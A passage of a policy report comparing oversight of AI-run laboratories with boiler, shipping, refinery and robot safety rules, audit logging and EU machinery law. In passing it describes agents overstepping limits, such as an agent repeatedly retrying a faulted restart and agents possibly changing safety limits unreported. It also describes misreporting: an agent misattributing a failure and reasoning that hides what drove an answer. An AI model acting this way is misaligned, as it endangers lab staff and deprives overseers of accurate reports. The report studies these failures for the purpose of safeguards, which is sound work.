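Regulators have already had to decide what should replace a person who watches dangerous machinery. Owners of boilers, ships and refineries wanted fewer people on duty, and regulators mostly agreed, provided the equipment could detect the known dangers and make itself safe. People kept some duties, such as starting the machine and testing its protections. Industrial robots followed a different course, because a person standing near a robot is more likely to be injured by it than to prevent an accident.

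### Boilers

A steam boiler heats water in a closed vessel. If the water runs low, the metal around the furnace overheats, and the vessel can burst. Traditionally, an attendant stayed close by to watch the water level and cut off the fuel if the water fell too low.

Sweden still requires constant supervision for some boilers, so that the operator can deal with a problem before it becomes dangerous. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Boilers*, an employer who wants only periodic monitoring must fit equipment that prevents a low fluid level, an excessive temperature and insufficient flow. An inspection body then tests the boiler and decides how often someone must check it and how quickly an operator must arrive after an alarm. The employer must follow that decision, even if less frequent checks would save on wages.

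New Zealand relaxed its boiler rules because the equipment had improved. The Bioenergy Association's *Code of Practice* credits stricter manufacturing standards and reliable, self-monitoring controls, and warns that the relaxation puts "substantial obligations" on whoever controls the boiler. In Britain, *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), from the workplace safety regulator HSE, attributes a significant increase in unmanned boilers mainly to more reliable electronic controls.

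The most detailed conditions are in the Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), which covers industrial boilers up to 32 bar. The guidance isn't law, but an owner who follows it will normally meet the legal duties. It describes five arrangements. Several of them depend on limiters, which shut off the burner when a reading passes a set point.

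| Arrangement | Where the trained boiler operator must be | What happens if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local control and alarms | Beside the boiler at all times | The operator acts |
| Fail-safe with alarm | On site, within five minutes of the boiler | The boiler shuts down and the operator comes |
| Automatic shutdown on limiters | Visits at least daily | The boiler shuts down and someone on site calls the operator |
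| Remotely monitored | Visits at least every 24 hours | The boiler shuts down and a monitoring centre calls the operator |
| Continuously monitored on limiters | Visits at least every 72 hours | As above, with automatic checks on water chemistry as well |

If the link to the monitoring centre fails, the system must sound an alarm when the boiler is visited daily, and the boiler must also shut itself down when visits are every 72 hours. A laboratory that relies on messages to somebody's phone overnight could adopt the stricter rule, so that its equipment goes into a safe state when the connection is lost instead of running with nobody able to intervene.

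The Combustion Engineering Association says the 72-hour arrangement is extremely rare because risk assessments tend to uncover unforeseen risks and the monitoring equipment is expensive. The cost of equipment and maintenance may therefore offset much of what owners save by removing the attendant.

Even a highly automated boiler needs an operator present while it warms up from cold and whenever somebody resets it after a safety shutdown. It might need only a daily visit during production and nobody at the weekend. Operators must test the water-level limiters weekly unless a risk assessment justifies another interval. The owner must review the boiler's design and its risk assessment before reducing supervision.

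The guidance forbids repeated attempts to restart a boiler except as part of a controlled search for the fault. Genentech's agent did roughly what this rule forbids when it kept retrying in the foaming well. A laboratory could program the same rule into its drivers, so that after a physical fault the equipment waits for a person to inspect it.

### Ships' engine rooms

Engineers traditionally kept watch in a ship's engine room day and night. The *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, set conditions for leaving the engine room empty part of the time. Under it, an owner who withdrew the watch had to keep the protections for an attended engine room and add new ones.

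Similar conditions later became binding through SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. A ship with an unattended engine room must be as safe in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring, as one with engineers in the room. Owners have to install systems that give early warning of fire and of water collecting in the bottom of the ship, and officers must be able to control the engines from the bridge. Countries must give special consideration to passenger ships that fly their flag.

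SOLAS also covers unanswered alarms. The alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin as well as the control room, and if nobody responds within a limited time, the system sounds a general alarm for the engineers. The duty engineer may sleep but must remain available. A laboratory that sends its overnight alerts to one graduate student could cheaply add a backup call to someone else.

When a boiler develops a fault, it should usually shut down. The *Machinery Installations General Requirements*, published in the New Zealand Gazette in 1989, cover ships' oil-fired boilers that are intended to run without manual supervision. These boilers must cut off their fuel and raise an alarm if the water runs low, the air supply fails or the flame goes out. But a ship that loses its main engine near rocks may be in more danger than one that runs a damaged engine for another ten minutes. SOLAS therefore lets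 the safety system stop the propulsion automatically only to avoid serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion.

AI-run laboratories also contain some equipment that can stop safely and some that has to keep running, so a rule requiring every machine to stop when an agent loses contact with its supervisor would make some machines more dangerous.

### How reliable a protective system has to be

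If a device replaces an attendant, the regulator needs a way to decide whether the device is good enough. The Combustion Engineering Association tells designers of new protective systems to follow IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The standard starts with how often a dangerous condition arises and how often people will tolerate the harm that could follow.

Suppose that a boiler's water level falls dangerously low once in ten years, and that the owner and regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 2,000 years. Each dangerous fall in the water level is a "demand" on the protective system, because the system has to act. The largest acceptable chance that it fails to act is:

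(1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 200

The system may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 200. IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Chance of failing on a demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

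The boiler needs SIL 2, but each level covers a tenfold range, so a SIL 2 rating alone doesn't guarantee that a system meets the target. A system that failed 1 time in 101 would be SIL 2, but it would allow an explosion about once in 1,000 years, twice the target rate.

The same arithmetic can put a value on a person. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, typically assumes that an operator fails to deal with an alarm about 1 time in 10, given clear instructions and enough time. If such an operator backs up the boiler's protective system, and the two fail independently, the system may fail on 1 demand in 20:

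1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

That is only SIL 1. Without the operator, the equipment has to be ten times as reliable to keep the same level of safety.

An inattentive person provides much less protection. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a boiler operator missed the same share of dangerous faults, the equipment would need to fail on no more than 1 demand in 173 with the operator present, compared with 1 in 200 without. A regulator would gain very little by requiring that operator. Programmers clicking through prompts do different work from boiler operators, but the example shows why a rule about checkpoints should take into account how well the person performs.

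A protective device may fail long before anyone needs it. A switch that detects low water can stick while the level is normal, and nothing appears to be wrong until the water falls. Engineers look for such hidden failures with proof tests, which make the device perform its protective action. For a simple device, the average chance that it has already failed when a demand arrives is roughly:

hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

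If the switch sticks once in 100 years on average and is tested annually, the chance that it is stuck when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 in 200, which just meets the boiler's target. If the owner lets the interval grow to two years, the chance doubles to 1 in 100, and the expected time between explosions falls from 2,000 years to 1,000. With weekly tests, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

These figures are correct only if the test finds every hidden fault and leaves the device working. The second condition was not met at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. According to the British regulators' *Buncefield: Why Did It Happen?* (2011), a petrol tank had an independent switch meant to stop filling when the level rose too high. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The staff did not understand this, and left the switch effectively inoperable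 after a test. When the tank's ordinary gauge stuck, petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded.

The arithmetic also depends on keeping the protective system independent of the controller that runs the machine. Suppose that the two share a water-level sensor, and that it sticks at a normal reading. The controller then stops adding water, while the protective system has no reason to act. If one in five dangerous conditions began this way, the boiler would explode about once every 49 years:

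1/10 × (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/200) = about 1/49 a year

Improving the rest of the protective system would barely help, because failures of the shared sensor would cause most of the explosions. British guidance therefore requires two low-water limiters that are mechanically and electrically independent of each other. But it lets one limiter share a probe with the ordinary controls if the probe meets the relevant standard, so some sharing is acceptable when another device covers the same failure.

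In a laboratory, an AI agent and its driver software do the job that the ordinary controller does on a boiler. A safety cut-out should therefore have its own sensor and not depend on one that the agent has labelled.

### Process plants

Chemical works and refineries use a version of the same method, IEC 61511, which covers the automatic systems that protect a plant when its operators or ordinary controls fail. Most of these plants never had a law like the boiler rules, which required someone to stay beside each vessel. Companies employed operators to watch instruments and follow written procedures, and gradually moved much of the watching into control rooms.

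A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, a controller that compares their readings with a limit, and valves or switches that make the plant safe. The company running the plant estimates how often each dangerous condition will arise, sets a target for each protective function, and tests those functions throughout the plant's life. Under IEC 61511, the company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary control system unless it designs that system to the safety standard too.

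The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows what can happen when a plant relies on people to stop a process in time. The US Chemical Safety Board describes the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Workers were restarting a unit and pumping flammable liquid into a tower about 170 feet high. The level gauge, which covered only the bottom ten feet or so, showed the level falling while the liquid rose past 150 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower had no device to stop the feed automatically if the liquid rose too high, so the control room operator was supposed to notice and act.

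The liquid overflowed into a venting system, escaped into the open air and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The Board found that operators were probably tired after working twelve-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

A more alert operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower but hardly any was leaving. But watching the main gauge more closely would not have helped, because it was wrong and the operator had no other way to see the level. A separate switch that cut off the feed at a set level would probably have prevented the disaster, if someone had kept it working. A scientist who approves an AI agent's request from home is in the same position as the operator if the screen shows only the readings that misled the agent.

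The main US rule for such plants is the process safety management standard, which OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, issued in 1992. It applies to sites that hold more than a threshold amount of certain dangerous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. Employers must analyse the hazards, repeat the analysis at least every five years, and maintain and test the emergency shutdown systems. Written procedures must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so the rule still depends on people being available.

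The rule is particularly strict about changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. Before making one, an employer must consider the technical reasons for it and its effect on safety, and follow a written process for authorising it. Affected workers must be trained before they start up the altered process. Replacing a part with an equivalent one does not count as a change. These requirements suit a refinery that makes the same products for months. An AI agent that altered a reaction every night might trigger a review each time, unless the original analysis had covered the whole range of reactions the agent could try.

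Most laboratories hold too little material for this rule to apply, and separate laboratory rules cover them. The rule also exempts remote sites where nobody normally works and employees visit only periodically. OSHA's job is to protect workers, and a site with no permanent staff exposes few of them to danger. The exemption makes sense only because those sites must also be far from other people and buildings, which an empty laboratory beneath a lecture theatre would not be.

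### Industrial robots

Factories generally protect people from robots by keeping them apart. The US machine-guarding rule requires employers to shield workers from dangerous moving parts. Another rule requires workers who service a machine to disconnect its energy sources and lock them off, so that a colleague cannot restart it by mistake. Neither rule requires anyone to watch a robot that is running normally behind a fence.

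OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors, describes how such a robot cell works. A fence with an interlocked gate surrounds the arm, and a separate limiting device can restrict how far the arm travels. OSHA defines this device as independent of the control program and the task program, so a mistake in either cannot move the boundary.

Human control becomes essential when somebody has to enter the fenced area with the power on, for instance to teach the robot a new movement. The arm may then move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, a limit that already appears in guidance from OSHA (1987). The person also holds a three-position enabling device, and the arm can move only while they keep it in the middle position. The arm stops if they let go, or if they squeeze too hard, as a frightened person might.

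The enabling device is a much better checkpoint than an "approve" button. The person holding it can see the machine, has an obvious reason to pay attention, and gives permission continuously, so the machine stops if that person faints. But it works only for somebody close to the arm, so requiring it would defeat the purpose of running a laboratory overnight.

Some robots share their workspace with people and have no fence between them. One method of protecting those people is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close a person is and the robot slows or stops in time. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain how to apply the method and its formula for the minimum distance. In simplified form, the formula is:

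minimum distance = distance the person covers before the robot stops + distance the robot covers before it stops + allowance for reach and measurement error

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm approaches at 1 metre a second. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to brake. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25. With an allowance of 0.20 metres, the system must begin to stop the arm when the two are 1.09 metres apart. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.69 metres. Nobody has to judge the distance by eye, but the system works only if its sensors detect the person.

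The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the separate specification for workspaces shared by people and robots. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that the first part covers robot manufacturers and the second covers the companies that install robots for particular jobs. The old edition required only a few safety functions, such as stopping or limiting speed, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, while the new one requires more than 20.

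The old edition also required much the same reliability of all safety-related controls. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says that the new edition has largely replaced this with a separate level for each function. This is closer to the boiler calculation, because a failed speed limit may matter more in one cell than in another. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that manufacturers must now address cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. That requirement is relevant to a robot that takes commands from an AI agent over a network.

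The standard has a significant gap for chemistry laboratories because the scope of its second part appears to exclude inherently dangerous loads, such as acids, bases and radiating materials (ISO, 2025). A robot arm that meets the standard may be safe to stand beside, but its owner still has to assess what would happen if it dropped a bottle of acid.

### What the accident figures show

In *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years of US records of fatal workplace injuries. Most involved stationary robots, and in most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of those workers were maintaining the robot.

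Injuries are more common, but the records are less complete. In *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and mobile robots caused 27, mainly to the legs and feet. The reports cover only injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and omit many states that run their own safety programmes.

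Both studies also could find only accidents whose written descriptions mentioned a robot. Neither can give a reliable rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the machines. The small annual count suggests that fatal robot accidents are rare, but it can't show whether robots became safer, partly because the number of robots rose greatly over the period.

The individual accidents are more informative about what a watching person could have done. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned a dirty light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the arm, following its program, struck him. Locking off the power would have prevented the accident, but a supervisor would have had to foresee that cleaning the sensor would let the robot continue. OSHA slides published by the robotics trade association A3 describe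 another case, in which a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

OSHA also cites older studies from Sweden and Japan, which found that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. A robot running alone behind a good fence is therefore probably less likely to crush someone than one with an attendant who keeps going inside. These findings don't apply to fires or toxic releases from an unattended laboratory.

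### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the industrial experience applies to laboratories. A laboratory can fit an independent thermal cut-out, test it regularly, and set equipment to enter a safe state when communications fail. It can also use a checksum, a short value calculated from a file, to find out whether anyone has changed a robot's safety settings. OSHA recommends this as a quick check during inspections. The check would be especially useful where an AI agent can write drivers, because it would reveal a changed limit even if the agent did not report it.

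OSHA prefers employers to remove a hazard or install physical protections before they turn to supervision, permits and written procedures, all of which depend on people doing the right thing every time. OSHA accepts that these measures are sometimes the best option, but a law that required only human approval would start with one of the weaker protections.

The comparison is weaker when the agent can change the task. OSHA says that a robot's movements are predictable if the object it handles and its surroundings stay the same. Even two identical robots in one factory should each have their own risk assessment, because a different path, tool or nearby wall may create a new hazard. By that reasoning, an agent that designs a new procedure every night needs a new assessment every night. Attended start-up, as in the boiler rules, is a modest burden for a boiler that then runs for weeks, but a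 laboratory that tries something new each night would need someone there for start-up every night.

Changing the task also changes the reliability calculation. The protective switch, tested once a year, was good enough for a boiler that became dangerous once in ten years. Suppose an agent trying unfamiliar reactions creates a dangerous condition once a month. The switch still fails about once in 100 years, but the next dangerous condition now comes within weeks of the failure, usually long before the annual test. Nearly every failure therefore leads to an accident, and the expected interval between accidents falls from 2,000 years to roughly 100.

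To meet the original target again, the switch could have a dangerous failure only about once in 2,000 years. That would be SIL 3 on the separate scale IEC 61508 uses for systems that face frequent demands. The agent has made the old certificate inadequate, even though the equipment hasn't changed. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers this indirect effect in a category for AI that is outside the protective system but can increase the demands on it.

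A laboratory may also have no sensible estimate of how often its agent will create danger. A boiler's owner can draw on decades of experience with failed pumps and stuck valves, but an agent may get a new model, new tools or a new research goal in the same month, and any of these could change the rate. Counting the commands that the protective system blocks would help, because each is a time the system had to act. But the laboratory would need to restart the count after a major change to the agent, and the count would not include dangers that the system cannot detect.

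The method also works only if someone has listed the hazards. Engineers design a low-water cut-out because they know that low water is dangerous, but they cannot design protection against an explosive by-product that nobody expects, and no SIL rating would make up for the missing protection. Unexpected products also occur in ordinary chemical plants, but an agent that searches for new reactions will probably encounter them more often.

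One answer is to approve a range of work instead of a single task. Chemical plants that make many products in the same vessel already do something similar when they analyse a family of recipes together. A laboratory might let its agent choose among twenty named reagents, in volumes up to two millilitres and at temperatures up to 60 °C, after a chemist has checked the worst combination. Anything beyond those limits would count as a change and wait for a review. Within them, the frequency of the agent's mistakes would matter much less, provided the worst mistake could not hurt anyone.

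This would suit work such as Carnegie Mellon's dye experiment, where the permitted range could be wide and the review brief, much better than it would suit an agent exploring unknown reactions in a one-litre vessel. The chemist might not be able to identify the worst case, and a range narrow enough to be safe might exclude the reactions the laboratory wanted to find. Industry has little precedent for leaving such work unattended.

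## What must be recorded for an audit

A laboratory that lets an agent work overnight within an approved range needs to be able to show afterwards that the agent stayed within that range. If nobody was in the room, an investigator looking into an injury, a lost sample or a disputed result has to rely on what the equipment recorded.

The cause of an accident can be hard to establish even when there is a witness. In 2016, a tank containing hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii, and the researcher beside it lost an arm. The fire department blamed a spark from a pressure gauge. Investigators working for the university later thought static electricity was more likely.

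### Tracing one accident

Suppose a flask of solvent cracks overnight. The approved procedure was to heat it to 60 °C, but the log shows 95 °C. Perhaps the agent requested 95 °C, the driver passed on the wrong number, or the heater stuck on. Perhaps the sensor misread the temperature and the flask cracked because of a flaw in the glass. Each explanation needs a different remedy, and the investigator needs several records to work out which explanation is right.

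| Record | What it would show about the flask |
|---|---|
| Approved procedure, and who approved it | Whether 60 °C was the intended temperature |
| Agent's commands, with times | What temperature the agent requested |
| Driver's commands to the heater | Whether the driver changed the number |
| Readings from a separate sensor | How hot the flask became |
| Calibration history | Whether to trust either sensor |
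| Limits in force at the time | Whether the driver should have refused 95 °C |
| Departures and approvals, with names | Whether somebody agreed to a higher temperature |
| Versions of the model, driver and instructions | What had changed since the last successful run |

An audit record should include any notes an agent inherited as well as its model version, because both can affect how it behaves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes an experiment in which an agent had to work out the composition of dye mixtures and then write general lessons for a successor. The first agent ended with an error score of 307, where zero is perfect. Its successor, working on new mixtures, scored 58. The notes may not explain the whole improvement, since the mixtures differed and, in a second pair of agents, the successor did slightly worse. But the successor in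 the first pair did plan its experiment around limits described in the notes, and a log of only the model's name would not show this.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's conversation log contains its instructions, commands and explanations. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that this log is not evidence of what the instruments physically did. For example, when Google's dye dilutions failed, the agent blamed poor mixing, and only the video revealed the physical causes.

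VERID, the digital-twin system in that experiment, records three sets of data, synchronised to one clock: snapshots of the digital twin before, during and after each block of commands; video and instrument readings; and a line-by-line log that connects the agent's code to the hardware's commands and the matching video frames. According to VERID's designers, conventional automation logs only whether a script finished.

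Even so, the snapshots contain volumes calculated by the software, not measured ones. They would have looked correct during the failed dilutions, even though each step passed on about 68–70% of the dye for most colours instead of the intended 50%.

The explanations in a log can also leave out the real reason for a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave AI models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but investigators should not have to depend on that.

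QuEra's recovery script runs without an agent, so a log of the agent's reasoning would contain nothing about a fault that occurred while the script was running. In noze's account, four instances of Claude shared the work of developing the script, whereas QuEra describes a single AI agent. Both descriptions may be fair, but an investigator would need to know that the reason for one change could be spread over four logs.

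People's actions need recording too. A list of commands to Tetsuwan's centrifuge would not show that an operator had carried the plate there.

### The rerun at Carnegie Mellon

The agent's rerun of the dose-response experiment at Carnegie Mellon is a useful case to reconstruct because nobody disputes the main events. An auditor could answer some questions, but not others, using the accounts from noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

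| Question | Answer in those accounts |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent reject the first run? | The readings saturated and R² fell below 0.9 |
| What did it change? | It took a fresh plate and halved the top concentration |
| Did a person approve the rerun? | No, the workflow let the agent decide |
| Who chose 0.9 as the threshold, and when? | Open |
| How many plates could the agent use, and did it discard any others? | Open |
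| Did the team keep the first plate's data? | Open |
| How strong was the dye stock, and who checked it? | Open |
| When did anyone last calibrate the pipette and the reader? | Open |
| Which driver versions were running? | Open |

An error in the strength of the stock would not show in the fitted curve. Suppose somebody had made the stock at double strength. The top concentration would then have been 400 micrograms per millilitre in the first run, which might explain the saturation, and 200 in the second. The second curve could still fit perfectly, because doubling every concentration leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If a drug had half its full effect at a true concentration of 20, the laboratory would report 10. An investigator could find this mistake only from the record of how the stock was made, or by measuring what was left of it.

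The equipment would make the reconstruction harder. According to noze, the robotic arm ran job files from a folder, the liquid handler was controlled through a Windows scripting interface, and the plate reader could be operated only with on-screen buttons. The laboratory could keep the job files, but clicks on a screen may leave no trace unless the reader's software logs them or another program records the screen. The three devices also involved three computers, and if their clocks differed by a minute, a measurement could appear to come before the step that produced the sample.

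### Pilot figures that disagree

Anthropic and its partners published different figures for the same work in some of the MHS pilots. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* and noze give the figures that accompanied Anthropic's announcement. QuEra's figures come from its own post, and Tetsuwan's come from the essay.

| Figure | With Anthropic's announcement | From the partner |
|---|---|---|
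| Time that four specialists spent on QuEra's earlier script | Several months | Two to three weeks |
| Reduction in the laser's noise | About tenfold | Fivefold |
| Sessions in which Tetsuwan's model beat the manufacturer's datasheet | 31 of 45 (p ≈ 0.001) | 33 of 45 (p ≈ 0.003) |

Anthropic introduced the case studies as details that its partners were sharing, so both versions may have come from the same partner. The left column therefore does not simply show a conflict between Anthropic's account and its partners'.

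The first disagreement affects how much labour the agent appears to have saved. The dates in the script's version history would settle the matter.

One of the two noise figures probably measures the laser's error signal and the other its frequency noise. QuEra also reports a roughly tenfold improvement at a second wavelength, so a reader could easily match a figure to the wrong laser. Recording the instrument, the units and the laser's wavelength beside each number would prevent this.

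Tetsuwan's figures can be checked with arithmetic. Its model predicted how precisely a robot would pipette, and a sign test asks how often it would win so many sessions if each one were a coin toss:

chance of 33 or more wins in 45 = 0.0012, or 0.0025 for a result at least as lopsided in either direction

chance of 31 or more wins in 45 = 0.008, or 0.016 in either direction

So 31 wins cannot give the p-value of 0.001 published with the announcement, but 33 wins can if the test is one-sided. Most likely, both p-values came from 33 wins, and 31 is a mistake or an earlier count. A list of the 45 sessions would show whether this is right.

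None of these differences concerns safety, and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* finds no sign of bad faith. But the differences appear in numbers the companies chose to publish and presumably checked. A routine overnight run would get less attention, so its records have to be good enough without anyone cleaning them up.

### Records in drug laboratories

Pharmaceutical laboratories already work under strict rules on records. The main US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997. It requires computers to generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and the signed record must show what the signature means, such as review or approval.

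In the University of Toronto's LC–MS campaign, the researcher raised an approved limit from 20 injections to 30 by writing directly to the campaign's record, a change that would test such a system. Under Part 11, the system would have to keep the old limit visible, along with the time of the change and the name of whoever made it.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. An AI agent makes data harder to attribute. Liu and colleagues' Toronto system attributes actions to the authenticated owner of the project's shared workspace. It also stores the agent's tool calls, so a reader can separate the agent's actions from the owner's. A laboratory that recorded only the owner's name could not separate them, but it could easily fix this by giving the agent its own account, linked to the person who authorised it.

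Drug regulators have also long dealt with laboratories that repeat a test until it passes. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results* (2006, revised in 2022) tells manufacturers to look for the cause of a failing result and to keep the result on file even if they find the cause. It also advises analysts to keep the test preparations when a surprising result has no obvious explanation, so discarding a plate straight away would often be a mistake. But drug laboratories also set criteria in advance for whether a test has worked, and a rerun under such a criterion would be routine. It therefore matters who chose 0.9 at Carnegie Mellon, and when.

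These rules apply to drug manufacturing and to certain safety and clinical studies, not to university research in general. They mainly cover data, so a laboratory could keep a complete audit trail for a measurement without recording that a robot arm knocked over a bottle.

### Event recorders and the Machinery Regulation

Robot event recorders are meant to record movement. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store its sensor readings and internal state. Winfield and colleagues later published a draft standard for the data that social robots should record.

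An aircraft's recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight and overwrites older data. That would be too short for some laboratory experiments. According to the preprint, AutoDNA's longest demonstration took 162.9 hours, so a 25-hour recorder would have kept only the last 15% of it. If the agent had added the wrong reagent on the first day and the mixture had caught fire on the sixth, the recorder would have overwritten the evidence of the mistake. A laboratory recorder should therefore cover the whole experiment and copy its data to another building in case of fire.

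The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets two logging requirements. First, control systems must be able to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine is on the market, for five years after each upload. The second requirement applies to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. If software performs a safety function in such a system, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data available for one year. National authorities can request either log, but only to check that the machine meets the Regulation's requirements.

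The five-year log would be useful if an agent or an engineer had altered a safety limit. But neither log has to include the agent's ordinary choices. Picking reagents is not a safety function, so a machine could comply fully without recording why it mixed two chemicals. The one-year period may also be too short for scientific disputes, which can start long after the experiment.

### What recent laboratory agents log

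The Toronto system comes closer to a complete record. Its experiment database keeps raw files, measurements, analyses, notes and each version of the plan. A second database holds conversations, tool calls and a ledger of what happened to every sample. Together they record each call in order, with its settings and result.

The records still have gaps. Two of the 28 samples produced no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. People had prepared the samples by hand, and Liu and colleagues leave for future work a single event log covering preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions. Without such a log, an investigator would struggle to tell whether somebody had put too little liquid in the wells or the instrument had failed to draw from them.

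People could also use the instrument directly through its manufacturer's software. On one such occasion, the system refused the agent's request to measure a sample. The published count of 12 refusals does not include this one because it happened after the team had exported the trace. An auditor would need the instrument's own log as well as the agent's.

### Before use, at intervals and after an incident

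The US process safety rule for chemical plants requires three checks that AI-run laboratories could copy. Employers must review a new or modified plant before starting it, audit their compliance at least every three years, and begin an investigation within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could have caused, a catastrophic release.

Before a laboratory is used, an audit would test its operating limits and check whether the log records refusals. It should also include a staged emergency. Liu and colleagues had not tested a campaign in which a predefined condition paused the work until a person decided whether to continue. For ordinary equipment, an engineer who did not build the system could do the audit. For work with toxic gases or pathogens, an outside certifier or the insurer's engineer would be better, because colleagues may be reluctant to delay a project.

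Periodic audits look for habits that developed after approval, such as skipped calibrations or limits that somebody raised for one experiment and never lowered. An institution's safety or quality staff could do them, and so could a cloud laboratory's customers, just as drug companies already audit their contractors.

An auditor who reads a sample of runs will find common problems but may miss rare ones. If 2% of runs contain an unapproved departure, an auditor who reads 50 runs has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance.

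Who should investigate an incident depends on the harm. A laboratory can investigate its own lost sample, preferably through somebody who was not involved. The workplace regulator should investigate injuries. A body like the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, is best suited to investigate a major explosion or release. The board's findings cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. The AI model's developer should help, since it may be the only party that knows whether the model changed, but it should not lead the investigation because it has a stake in the findings.

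### Cost, trade secrets and data nobody reads

Everything except video is cheap to store. Twenty sensors that each store 16 bytes a second produce about 10 gigabytes a year in total. One camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, or nearly 16 terabytes a year. A laboratory could keep the readings and commands for years and delete video after a month unless something went wrong.

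The larger burden is staff time, which is a strong objection for small university groups because they have no quality department. It would be unreasonable to make them follow pharmaceutical rules for experiments with coloured water. The record-keeping duty could instead depend on the hazard, so that a group working with harmless materials would have to keep only the logs its software produces automatically.

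Companies may also object, correctly, that the logs contain their recipes, since a complete record of an experiment is enough to copy it. For decades, the process safety rule has required employers to give incident investigators the information they need, even if it is a trade secret, but has let employers require them to sign confidentiality agreements. A laboratory can also deposit a checksum of each day's log with an outside party. The checksum reveals nothing about the recipe, but if someone later changed the log, it would no longer match the checksum. A match does not prove that the original log was accurate.

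To meet the last objection, that nobody will read all this data, a laboratory could use software to select what a person reviews. Airlines use software to search the data from routine flights for events such as an unusually steep descent, so that analysts need to look only at those. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, likewise accepts validated "exception reports" that pick out predetermined kinds of abnormal data for a reviewer. A laboratory's software could compare every command with the approved procedure and send a reviewer only the differences. It would miss any problem it had not been set up to detect, so the reviewer should also read the records of a few runs chosen at random.

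## Which rules apply now, and where they stop

Most of the law that covers an AI-run laboratory does not mention AI. An employer must give its workers the same protection whether a technician or an AI agent starts the centrifuge, and the maker of a robot arm must make it safe whoever programs it. The fourth premise of the case for regulation begins with the claim that present rules leave a gap. They do, but the gap is smaller than the lack of laws about laboratory agents might suggest. Machines are covered fairly thoroughly, at least in Europe, but the rules on who checks an experiment are patchy.

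### What the EU requires of the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most equipment with powered moving parts, including robot arms and liquid handlers. Before selling a machine or first using it, the manufacturer must assess its hazards, remove or guard against them, and declare that the machine meets a list of safety requirements.

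Several of these requirements affect machines that run without a person in the room. A failed network connection must not create a hazard. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct the machine. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in ways that could be dangerous. A driver that let an agent raise a safety limit by editing a description would probably break this rule.

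Manufacturers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This requirement fits the evidence on vigilance since Mackworth's experiments, and it counts against any design that is safe only while someone watches a screen all night.

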